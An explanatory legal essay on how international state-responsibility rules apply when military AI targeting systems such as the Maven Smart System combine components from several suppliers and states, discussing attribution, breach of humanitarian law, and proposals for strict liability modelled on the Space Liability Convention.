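# State responsibility for harm caused by military AI built from several suppliers' components

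## How military AI is assembled from many suppliers, and what state responsibility asks

State responsibility is the international law on when a state has committed a wrongful act and what it then owes. Its rules predate artificial intelligence and cover a state's armed forces just as they cover its police and courts. They are harder to apply to military AI because many parties contribute to a single attack. An army may find a target with a model from one company, running inside another company's software, on a third company's computers, with data from an ally. Some of those companies may be foreign. If the attack unlawfully kills civilians, the states that might be responsible include the deploying state, whose forces used the system; the supplier states, which are the home states of the companies that provided its parts; the host state, where the computers are located; and the ally that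 provided the data.

Lawyers disagree about how many of these states can be held responsible under existing law. An accountability gap exists when serious harm occurs and nobody can hold any state responsible for it. It may result from the rules themselves, missing proof or the lack of a court that could hear the case.

### The layers of a targeting system

Much of the AI that armed forces now use in targeting is decision-support software, which recommends targets or actions for a human to approve. These systems have roughly five layers.

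The bottom layer consists of sensors and data: satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications, and databases that list known sites and their uses. State agencies gather most of this, though commercial satellite firms sell images and allies share intelligence. The volume of data is a large part of the case for using AI. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, an American satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. The figure appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Data can also become outdated. A barracks may become a clinic, but the database will still list it as a barracks until somebody corrects the entry.

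The next components are the AI models. Computer-vision models find and label objects in images, and developers often train them for that one task. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from web text, books and code. They can answer an analyst's questions in ordinary language or look for patterns across thousands of the vision models' detections.

An integrating platform joins the models to the data and shows the result on one screen, usually as a map. It also supports the workflow, from reviewing a detection to choosing a weapon. The company that builds the platform strongly influences which outside models can connect to it and how their output reaches the operator.

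The platform and models run on servers, which the military may own or rent from a cloud provider. The servers may be in another country, like the Amazon data centres that Iran struck in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026. The last layer is the weapon, which an arms manufacturer builds and the armed forces load and fire, much as they did before AI.

Military AI differs from older arms purchases mainly in the supplier's role after delivery. A maker of shells has little to do with them once the army has them. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expect, in *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), that many AI products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinement from their suppliers during use. They add that a military without the technical knowledge to run a system alone will depend on the supplier's advice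 while it fights. They infer this trend from a few public cases, and note that companies have maintained weapons and trained soldiers for centuries.

People still work between the layers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports how Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* describes the American process. After a commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write the orders for each unit. An error in the database can pass through every later step if nobody checks it against the evidence.

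### The Maven Smart System

The US Department of Defense's Maven Smart System is the best-documented system of this kind. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it. According to CSIS, the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, when the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said the same month that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) describes this consolidation.

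Each layer has its own supplier. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. In 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a government body, took charge of producing the computer-vision models. Palantir is the main software integrator. The platform runs on Amazon Web Services, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI). The language model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. It reached Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform after Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership in November 2024. The Pentagon's AI office took over supervision of the whole system in spring 2026 and had been renamed the SIO by November. *Questions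 about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported calls for the office to tell the public more about itself.

All the companies in that list are American, so Maven is a much better example of the problem of many suppliers than of the problem of many states. But NATO allies also use it, and if an ally used it in a strike, the ally would be the deploying state and the United States the supplier state. Maven also includes a tool that speeds up the release of intelligence to partner countries, so its output can be used in another state's attack.

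In public demonstrations of the system, a vision model spots a possible target in live video and draws a yellow box around it. The operator selects the box, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen. CSIS notes that in an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises an interview in which Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds of planning per strike, but the figure comes from a vendor and leaves out any time other people spend on checking.

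Claude seems to have been an addition to Maven, which could work without it. Defense One points out that the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any large language model. According to Joshi, Claude helped coordinate the other modules and gave the operator a simpler way to use them, but did not recommend targets directly.

The Pentagon also replaced Claude, after falling out with Anthropic over contract limits on the model's use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that the work on Maven had switched over "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Sankar listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and some with freely downloadable weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build applications on the system choose among them, so two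 target nominations from the same week may rest on different models. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* explained before the switch that when the model changes, the military has to reconfigure the data going in and check again that the replacement behaves as expected.

The Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic could disable its model or alter the model's behaviour before or during operations, according to a filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*. Anthropic answered that it can neither see nor control a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that it has no "kill switch". It added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In August 2026 a federal judge in one of two lawsuits between them found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national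 security systems, as MeriTalk reported. The finding does not cover changes made before delivery, and the military may or may not test a model well enough to notice them. Where a military uses a model through the supplier's own servers, the supplier can change it at any time.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI lets his planners do in seconds what used to take hours or days. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said in a television interview in March that his company's products were "integrated with Anthropic", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*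 (2026). Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) records Sankar's prediction that people would remember the campaign as the first large combat operation that AI had really driven, though he too was talking about his own company's product. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when reporters asked how Maven had performed, and Al-Monitor (2026) only assumed that the system had helped to keep up the pace of strikes.

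The more specific claims come from anonymous sources. According to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, sources told *The Wall Street Journal* that the military used Claude for intelligence assessments, for identifying targets and for simulating battles before the first strikes. The Center thought this most likely happened through Palantir. *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*, in The Washington Post, cites "three people familiar with the system" for its statement that Maven was helping with real-time targeting and with ranking targets. These accounts give AI a larger role in choosing targets than Joshi's description of Claude does, and a larger one than Palantir acknowledges. Sankar has flatly denied that AI picks the targets.

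Fortune (2026) reported that until shortly before the war Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, so if Maven used a language model in the opening days, it was almost certainly Claude. The legal scholar Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026) that Karp has confirmed Claude's use in the war but refused to discuss details. The details a lawyer would want most are missing. None of these accounts connects an output of Claude with a particular strike, and RUSI found it unclear how closely humans supervised the AI functions in a campaign that included the strike on a school in the town of Minab.

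### The two conditions of a wrongful act

To determine which state is responsible for a strike, lawyers start from the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), or the Articles. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted them on 3 August 2001. They are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them that December and left open whether they should ever become one. Their authority comes from custom, the practice that states follow because they accept it as law. The commentary that the International Law Commission (2007) published with the text describes the project as "codification and progressive development", so only parts of the text recorded law that was already settled in 2001. Courts and governments now treat most of it as custom. The International Court of Justice had already recognised the rule that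 a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs as customary in 1999.

Article 2 sets two conditions. An action or omission must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations.

In law, attribution means treating the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of a state. (In cybersecurity, it means finding out who carried out an attack.) A state organ, such as the armed forces, is part of the state, so anything it does in its official role is the state's act, even if it exceeds its orders. A private company does not become a state organ merely by selling to the government. Its conduct is attributed to the state only if another rule applies, for example because the company was acting on the state's instructions.

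The International Law Commission wrote in the commentary that a state cannot act of itself, and that an act of state must involve an action or omission by a human being or a group. A model's wrong label is therefore not in itself anybody's act. The conduct to examine is that of the people who bought the system, tested it or failed to, supplied its data, approved the target and fired.

A state breaches an obligation when its conduct does not conform to what the obligation requires. The Articles set out general rules on state responsibility, but the obligations about war and weapons come from treaties and customary international law. Failing to act can also be a breach. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did not warn other states.

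Many lawyers call this kind of responsibility "objective", meaning that a claimant need not prove that anyone in the government intended harm. The Commission avoided the word. It held that the Articles impose no general requirement of fault, but that a particular obligation may. Genocide, for instance, requires an intent to destroy a group, and a state breaches some duties to prevent harm only if it fails to take enough care. After a mistaken air strike, a state therefore has no defence under the Articles merely because nobody wished to kill civilians. It may still have a defence under the law of war if the attacker took the care that law requires, and much of the argument about AI depends on this difference.

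The Articles deal only with states, so a company cannot owe reparation under them, however large its part in the harm. Damage alone does not make a state responsible, because in the Commission's words "international responsibility results exclusively from a wrongful act contrary to international law". A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing and make full reparation for the injury. More than one state can be responsible for the same events, although as a rule each is responsible for its own conduct.

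The same strike may also give rise to criminal liability for individuals and civil liability for companies. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove that person's own part and state of mind. A civil court may order a company to pay damages under national law, for instance for a defective product. Article 58 leaves individual responsibility unaffected, and a state may be responsible for a strike even when no prosecutor can identify a guilty person.

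### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The most important obligations for an attack in wartime come from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict. Three of its principles recur in discussions of AI targeting. They are set out most fully in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it, but the principles also bind states as customary law.

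Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are.

Proportionality applies when civilians are near a lawful target. It prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the commander could expect beforehand from the information available. Civilian deaths therefore don't by themselves make an attack unlawful, and an attack can break the rule even if it kills nobody.

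Under the duty to take precautions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm, and they must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

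AI now bears on all three. RUSI's list of tasks for AI tools in the targeting cycle includes identifying people and objects, which bears on distinction, and estimating collateral damage, which informs the judgement of proportionality. An officer may also consult the same software when verifying a target, in which case the precaution relies on the same source as the identification it is supposed to check.

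### Five states and one strike

Suppose that State A is at war with State E and uses a decision-support system that nominates targets for A's officers to approve. The system's model comes from a company in State B and runs in a data centre in State C. The intelligence service of State D, an ally of A, supplies location data. Acting on a nomination, A's air force hits a building in E that contains nothing of military value and kills the civilians inside. The example leaves aside the separate question of whether A was entitled to go to war under the UN Charter.

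A tested the system before fielding it and found that 2% of the people and objects it nominated were not lawful targets, or about 20 errors in every 1,000 nominations. This rate does not predict civilian deaths, because officers may catch some of the errors and the model may perform worse on a battlefield than on a test range. The strike could have come about in three ways.

- **The update.** The company changes the model without announcing it, and the error rate rises to 9%, or about 90 in 1,000. A's officers go on trusting a system that they believe to be wrong 2% of the time.
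- **The old data.** The model works as it did in the tests, but D's location data are out of date. The building had a military use once and has a civilian one now.
- **The unchecked approval.** The model and the data are as good as A believed. A's operators approve the nominations without checking them, and this one was among the 2%.

A's air force carried out the strike in every version, so attribution to A is simple and the dispute will be about breach. The other states' positions depend on the version. In the one with the update, a claim against B has to overcome the fact that a private company changed the model, perhaps without B's government knowing. In the one with the old data, D cannot make that argument because its intelligence service is a state organ, but it can ask which of its own obligations it broke by passing on a stale location. In the one with the unchecked approval, B and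 D have little to answer for beyond having helped A at all. C only let the servers run in every version, so a case against it would have to rest on a failure to act.

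## The view that the deploying state answers for the whole system

One answer to the State A example is that A is responsible for what its air force did, whoever built the software. Lawyers who take this view accept that AI systems make errors nobody can fully explain, but argue that an attack by a state's armed forces is legally that state's act even when the error is unexplained. Some opponents of autonomous weapons agree. A 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic warned of a lack of accountability for "killer robots", but found that lawyers could assign state responsibility "relatively easily to the user state" (quoted in Magdalena Pacholska, *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, 2022). A few scholars disagree, arguing that a state must have direct and effective control over a fully autonomous machine before the machine's conduct counts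 as the state's.

### Armed forces as state organs

The rule on state organs, Article 4 of the Articles, applies whatever the organ's function or rank. The International Law Commission notes in its commentary that claims commissions after the Second World War applied the rule to mayors and police officers. The rule also covers commercial dealings, so when a state organ signs a contract, the state has acted. State A therefore acts when its own officials buy an AI system, accept it after tests or approve one of its nominations.

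The Commission also treats the state as a single unit, however its own law divides it up. If State A's air force blames the procurement agency for accepting a bad model, that internal dispute gives A no defence against State E's claim.

Under Article 7, an organ's official acts still count as the state's when they exceed the organ's authority or contravene its instructions. The Commission's main illustration is the *Caire* case, decided in 1929. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their status as officers and had used means that this status gave them. Spain had defended the rule in 1898 on the practical ground that, without it, victims would usually be unable to prove whether an official had acted on orders. If A's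 standing orders require officers to compare every nomination with fresh imagery, and the officers skip that step, the strike is still A's act.

Purely private conduct falls outside Article 7, but a soldier who fires the army's weapons through the army's targeting system will rarely be acting privately. The law of war may remove even this exception. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Paola Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, reports that some commentators read this as covering soldiers' private acts too, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting officially or privately.

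Attribution under Articles 4 and 7 does not depend on fault or on the tool that the organ uses, so the number of suppliers makes no difference. A strike by US Central Command using the Maven Smart System would be an act of the United States whether the language model came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Recent writing on autonomous cyber weapons applies the same reasoning. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) treats the conduct of a state organ as the state's "irrespective of what executed the individual action", and finds that autonomy instead makes the responsibility of individuals less certain. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, warn against using Article 8 to attribute such conduct to the state. That article covers people outside the state's organs who act on its instructions or under its direction or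 control, and the International Court of Justice's test for control is demanding, so applying it to a state's own cyber command would only make the case harder to prove. Francine Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, likewise finds no difficulty with attribution when the Israeli, Russian or Ukrainian armed forces fight with the aid of AI, but finds it complicated when an armed group outside the state does so.

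### Pacholska's example of the fleeing villagers

Pacholska tests the rule on an imagined attack. An automated weapon system guards State Alpha's base near the front line. The system classes people as threats if they carry a weapon, come within a set perimeter and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings. One evening an armed group attacks a nearby village. The villagers flee towards the base in the dark, some carrying machetes to protect themselves, and don't respond to the lights and audio warnings.

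In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look at the approaching group and authorises fire after they confirm that it seems hostile. In the other, the system is fully autonomous and fires without human approval.

Pacholska finds it defensible to say that Alpha broke no rule in the version with the sentries, if the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake. Lawyers disagree about that defence, but she insists that AI has nothing to do with it, since the legal result is the same whether the wrong information came from an advanced model or from the sentries.

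Where the system fired by itself, Pacholska finds a breach, because Alpha did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The breach is attributable to Alpha because the duty to verify rested on the commander, an organ of Alpha, who decided to use a weapon that would attack without verification. In her view, establishing Alpha's responsibility does not require proof of culpability or of a causal link between the physical action and the harm.

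Her example suggests that a state gains nothing by removing people from the decision. The strike is Alpha's act in both versions, but Alpha has a possible defence only in the version with the sentries, where somebody looked. A decision-support system with an officer approving each target resembles that version. A strike made with it is easy to attribute to the state, but whether the state breached an obligation is open to argument.

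When Pacholska wrote, she regarded fully autonomous weapons as hypothetical. In *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, Aurel Sari discusses a June 2026 *New Scientist* report, based on information from the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, that Ukraine had used fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in a one-off test in mid-2024. The test may not contradict Pacholska, because she reserves "fully autonomous" for weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework, and a drone could find and attack a soldier unaided without that ability.

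### Gaeta on unintended engagements

The US Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for an autonomous weapon's attack on something its operator did not mean to hit. Flawed training data, bad input data or a fault in the wider system can cause one. Holding the deploying state responsible is harder to justify for such an attack than for an ordinary mistake, because the operator may have chosen a lawful target and the machine hit something else.

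Gaeta nevertheless thinks the strike is plainly an act of the state, because members of the armed forces launched it and their conduct is the state's under Article 4, whatever weapon they choose. However sophisticated the software, it remains a tool of the person who uses it, or in IHL terms a means of warfare. If the attack broke a rule of IHL, the state is responsible unless one of the recognised excuses applies. The only one she considers potentially relevant is *force majeure*, which covers irresistible or unforeseen events, and she doubts a state could easily meet its conditions.

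She also relies on the fact that the prohibitions on unlawful attacks in the rules of war bind the warring parties directly. A state therefore cannot escape them by removing the human operator from a weapon. Some other treaties require a state to make a particular person do something. The law of the sea, for example, obliges a state to require the masters of its ships to rescue people in distress, so lawyers have asked what happens when a ship has no master on board.

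Gaeta's last argument is about policy. States already disclose little about how they conduct their attacks, and if the output of inexplicable software did not count as the state's act, a government could answer any allegation by blaming the software. She calls the suggestion that such output is not the state's act "a dangerous intellectual exercise". Her argument does not by itself prove what the law is, but it supports a conclusion that the text of Article 4 already favours.

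Gaeta writes about weapons that choose and strike targets without supervision. If she is right about those, the conclusion is even stronger for the system in the State A example, where an officer approved the target and an aircrew attacked it.

### Boutin's four scenarios

Bérénice Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, also concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states, but she thinks her colleagues pass too quickly over a difficulty with attribution. A state can act only through human beings, as Milanovic (2020) and the Commission also say, so there must be some human conduct to attribute. Boutin adds that this conduct must have caused or contributed to the breach. She argues that if an operator has no real influence over what a machine does, the operator's conduct may not be a basis for attribution.

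She therefore looks for the people whose decisions did make a difference. Her four scenarios differ in how much control the operator has.

| How the system works | Boutin's example | Whose conduct links the breach to the state |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has direct and genuine control | Object recognition as an aid to an operator who can also see the scene | The operator |
| The system works alone once somebody activates it | Air defence in automatic mode | The military or political decision-makers who deployed it and set its limits |
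| The system recommends and the operator decides | Software that suggests targets | The operator, or those who adopted and deployed the system, depending on how real the operator's control was |
| The system is an independent agent beyond human control | None yet | Perhaps nobody, so the system itself might count as the state's agent |

For automatic air defence, Boutin gives little weight to the operator's power to abort an attack. The operator has very little time and a poor view of the situation, so the more important decisions come earlier.

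Target-recommendation software is the closest to Maven and to State A's system. The operator can formally reject each suggestion, but Boutin says the software's speed and scale may make a genuine check impossible in practice, and that people tend to follow its recommendations. When that happens, she would rather base the state's responsibility on the conduct of those who chose the system, because they could examine its limits and decide how much human control to require. A decision to field a system without checking its reliability can itself contribute to violations on the battlefield.

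Boutin describes the independent agent as speculative. Such a machine might evolve beyond human control and perhaps be sentient, and the link between its behaviour and any human act could be "too vague and weak" for attribution.

### Whether attribution depends on causation

Gaeta and Rohit Gupta (*Who Let the Bots Out*, Verfassungsblog, 2024) reject the causal condition. According to the Commission's commentary, attribution rests on criteria set by international law, "not on the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". Roberto Ago, who designed the basic structure of the Articles, had gone further in an earlier report, describing attribution as a normative operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. In Gaeta's account, a soldier's act is the state's act because the soldier was performing a function of the state. Causation may still matter to whether the state breached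 an obligation, if that obligation requires it.

She also points out that under Boutin's condition, if a state's forces carried out an unlawful attack but no human conduct had caused the breach, the attack would violate international law without being a wrongful act by any state. The Articles have no category for such an event.

The Commission's text supports Boutin somewhat more than these critics suggest. The Commission calls it "crucial" that an event be "sufficiently connected to conduct" attributable to the state, but does not define the connection. Its sentence about causality also includes the word "mere", so a causal link may be relevant to attribution even if it is not sufficient. Still, "sufficiently connected" sounds like a low threshold, which a decision to use a weapon in an attack should easily meet.

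Boutin's condition would free few, if any, deploying states from responsibility. She herself writes that wrongful conduct involving AI can "still and always" be traced back to human choices. Someone in the armed forces has bought the system, connected it to weapons or data, and started it. Gaeta objects to the condition on this basis. If the decision to deploy is a close enough cause when an air defence system fires automatically, she sees no reason why it should stop being one when the system is more autonomous. If cause is understood this broadly, the test excludes nothing and is unnecessary.

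The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Gaeta describes Boutin's most advanced scenario as a weapon that works without any possibility of operator intervention. But in her discussion of air defence, Boutin covers weapons that work alone after activation and attributes their conduct to the state. Her doubts about attribution concern a machine that nobody has built. Gupta writes that Boutin absolves the state even in that case, but this overlooks the alternative route to attribution that Boutin proposes.

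Boutin's approach affects which conduct a court would examine. If the decisive conduct is an officer's approval of an attack, the evidence is what the officer saw and how long the officer took. If it is the decision to field the system, the evidence includes test results, contracts and the number of targets that commanders expected each officer to clear. Examining the fielding decision may reveal more about an attack planned in seconds. Gaeta's approach also allows this inquiry, since procurement officials are state organs too.

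The difference could matter more in a coalition. Suppose an ally chose and configured a targeting system for everyone, and A's officers approved the targets it nominated too quickly to check them. For Gaeta, the strike is A's act because A's officers attacked. Boutin might find their approval too superficial to count, and would then have to look for someone else in A whose decision contributed. She would almost certainly find one, because A's commanders agreed to fight with the system, but she might also find a significant human decision in the allied state.

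### Proposals to treat AI systems as state agents or organs

Some lawyers would attribute a highly autonomous system's behaviour to the state without looking for a human act. Boutin suggests that such a system could fall under Article 8, as an agent acting under the state's instructions, direction or control. She has doubts about this because it implies that machines can be independent agents with a degree of subjectivity, and she would prefer the law to preserve the role of humans.

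Pacholska makes a similar proposal out of concern for commanders. A complex weapon might pass its legal review and still malfunction when a commander uses it in conditions just like those of the tests. If the state's responsibility depends on the commander having acted wrongly, she thinks the commander would have to face disciplinary or even criminal charges, which seems unfair. She therefore suggests reading Article 4 as if it said "organs or agents", and counting fully autonomous weapons among the agents. In the *Reparation for Injuries* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations very broadly, as any person through whom the organisation acts. Pacholska sees nothing in the definition that would prevent extending it to objects. Her proposal would give the machine no moral standing, and she says it concerns what the law should become.

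According to Gupta, Jaemin Lee goes further and argues that a state might bring an AI system within Article 4 by delegating authority to it. Lee's argument relies on the article letting a state's own law help determine which persons and entities are its organs.

None of these proposals fits the text easily. The Court spoke of a "person". The Commission's commentary explains "person or entity" as any natural or legal person, and gives office-holders, departments, commissions and other public bodies as examples. Gupta objects that supporters show only that nothing forbids the idea, when they need a positive basis for it in the law of responsibility.

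Boutin suggests that Article 7 could cover a machine that exceeds its instructions. Gaeta answers that Article 7 does not extend to conduct attributed under Article 8, and the Commission's commentary confirms this. Boutin's proposal would therefore be least reliable when the machine departed from its instructions, the situation it is meant to address. It also requires the state to direct or control a system that, in her scenario, has escaped human control. Pacholska's version avoids both problems because Article 7 does apply to organs.

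Her concern for the commander is weaker than it first appears, because a finding against a state convicts nobody and a criminal court would have to consider the commander's own state of mind. Treating a machine as an agent could also make some claims harder to prove. Pacholska thinks that the rule of distinction contains an element of intent, and if the actor is a machine, a court would have no beliefs or intentions to examine except those of the humans who deployed it. These proposals are unnecessary for the systems that armed forces use now, because Article 4 already covers the armed forces' use of them.

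### The three versions of State A's strike

In the version with the update, A's officers approved the target and its air force attacked, so the strike is A's act. The officers did not know the company had changed the model, which may help A argue that it took proper precautions, but this does not make the strike the company's act. Boutin would also examine the decision to field software that a supplier could change without notice, which might lead to a separate claim that A failed in its duties when it acquired the system.

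In the version with the old data, A's air force is still an organ of A, even though State D contributed to the error. If A believes its ally misled it, it can take that up with D, but it cannot avoid responsibility to E by pointing out that the location came from D.

Attribution is just as simple where A's operators approved the nomination without checking it, even if they had orders to check. If commanders had set a pace that made checking impossible, Boutin would rely on the commanders' decision, and the strike would still be A's act.

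The deploying-state view is a convincing account of attribution, but it does not settle whether the state breached an obligation. Gaeta and Pacholska agree that all three strikes would be attributable to A, yet they could disagree about whether A broke the law. Pacholska thinks an honest and reasonable mistake can mean that the attack did not violate the principle of distinction. Gaeta thinks such a mistake makes no difference under many of the rules on attacks, including the prohibition on attacking civilians. The strike that followed the secret update could therefore be attributable to A, and A could still, on Pacholska's reading, owe no reparation for it.

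A case against A also does not rule out a case against another state. The Commission accepts that the same conduct may even be attributable to several states at once. A finding that A broke the law would not settle whether D acted unlawfully by passing on an outdated location.

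## The view that harm can occur without a wrongful act, so new liability rules are needed

If State A's strike after the secret update broke no rule, the families in State E would get nothing, even though nobody disputes that State A's air force killed their relatives. Some lawyers conclude that such cases need a separate liability rule, which would require states to pay for the harm without proof of a wrongful act.

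### The case for liability without a breach

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argues in *AI and the Actual IHL Accountability Gap* (2022) that the problem is much older than AI, because the law of war has always lacked a remedy for civilian harm that is "awful but lawful". New weapons make this gap more obvious because they put more distance between a person's decision and its effects, which leaves more room for errors that are nobody's fault.

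AI also makes the rate of such errors predictable. Suppose A's tests found 20 wrong nominations in every 1,000, and its officers catch 15 of them. A can then expect five attacks on the wrong target for every 1,000 nominations, though it cannot tell in advance which five. In each case the officers may have done everything feasible. Whether fielding a system with a known error rate is itself a breach is a separate question. If A broke no rule, the victims bear the harm from a risk that A accepted in exchange for speed. Many national legal systems impose strict liability for blasting and other dangerous activities, so whoever carries on the activity pays for the damage, however careful they were.

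Another argument is that a rule based on fault gives A no financial reason to do more once it has met the legal standard of care. Suppose a second check costs $200,000 per 1,000 nominations and prevents two of the five wrong strikes. If A had to pay $500,000 for each wrong strike, the check would save it $1 million in compensation. A would also have to consider the $1.5 million it would owe for the other three strikes when deciding how often to use the system.

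When a system has several suppliers, the main advantage of strict liability may be practical. To prove fault, a claimant might need A's test results, the company's record of changes to the model and the age of D's location data, most of which is secret. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault, and A and its suppliers can argue about it afterwards.

### Crootof's war torts and Geiss's strict liability

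Crootof has proposed two versions of "war torts", named after the branch of national law that makes people pay for injuries they cause. *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) deals with weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Such a weapon might destroy a village or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so no court could convict anyone of a war crime. The paper defines war torts as serious violations of international humanitarian law that give rise to state responsibility. A claimant would not have to show that any individual was guilty, but would still have to show a violation, so this version does not help the families if A's strike was lawful.

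Crootof's later article, *War Torts* (2022), proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. Harm to a civilian triggers liability for the state that caused it, and the claimant must show the harm and its cause. The proposal covers all weapons, so it applies whether a building was targeted because of a model's output, an officer's decision or an old map.

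The international lawyer Robin Geiss made a narrower case in *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015). He argued that a state which gains a military advantage from an unpredictable technology should be liable when the technology's risks materialise. The state using the weapon would pay if the claimant showed that the weapon had caused the damage. The claimant would not have to explain the malfunction or prove that anyone was careless. Geiss suggested strict liability only in some situations, because war differs from other dangerous activities in that some of the damage is lawful.

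Geiss was writing about autonomous weapons, but State A's system only recommends targets. Of these proposals, only Crootof's 2022 version would clearly compensate the families in E.

### The Space Liability Convention

Geiss pointed to space law as a precedent. The 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects makes states pay for certain accidents whether or not they did anything wrong.

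Liability falls on the "launching state", which is any state that launches a space object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. An object can have several launching states. If it causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, their liability is absolute, so the claimant need only prove the damage and its cause. If it damages another state's satellite in space, a launching state is liable only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. The difference makes sense because people on the ground have no part in the activity, while satellite operators have chosen to take the risk.

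States that launch an object jointly are "jointly and severally" liable, so the victim's state can claim the whole sum from any of them. The state that pays can then recover shares from the others, and the launching states may agree on those shares beforehand.

The treaty's best-known case began in January 1978, when *Cosmos 954*, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the search and clean-up. The Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. Absolute liability gave Canada a strong claim, but the two governments still settled the amount by negotiation.

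### Applying the launching-state rules to State A's system

A new treaty could make states absolutely liable for AI-related harm to civilians, but liable for damage to an ally's equipment only if they were at fault. Neither rule would make State A pay compensation for lawfully killing State E's soldiers. The harder problem is deciding which states would count as the equivalent of "launching states" under the Space Liability Convention.

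| State | Part in the strike | Closest role in the 1972 Convention | Liable if the definition is copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attacks the building | Launches the object | Yes |
| B | Home of the model's maker | None | No |
| C | Hosts the servers | Provides territory or a facility | Doubtful, since the weapon leaves from elsewhere |
| D | Sends location data | Takes part in a joint launch | Doubtful, since D launches nothing |

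The Convention counts component parts as part of the space object, but a state does not become a launching state just because one of its companies made a component. If states copied its definition of a launching state into the law of war, A would have to pay, but the supplier states probably would not. To make B liable, states would have to add a category for the home states of component makers.

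Suppose they did, and also included D. E could then collect all of a $10 million claim from D, perhaps because A refused to pay. If A and D had agreed on an 80–20 split, D would have to recover $8 million from A. This protects the victims from disputes among the states, but it exposes D and B to the cost of a war they may not control. They might respond by demanding more control over A's use of the system, or by refusing to supply it.

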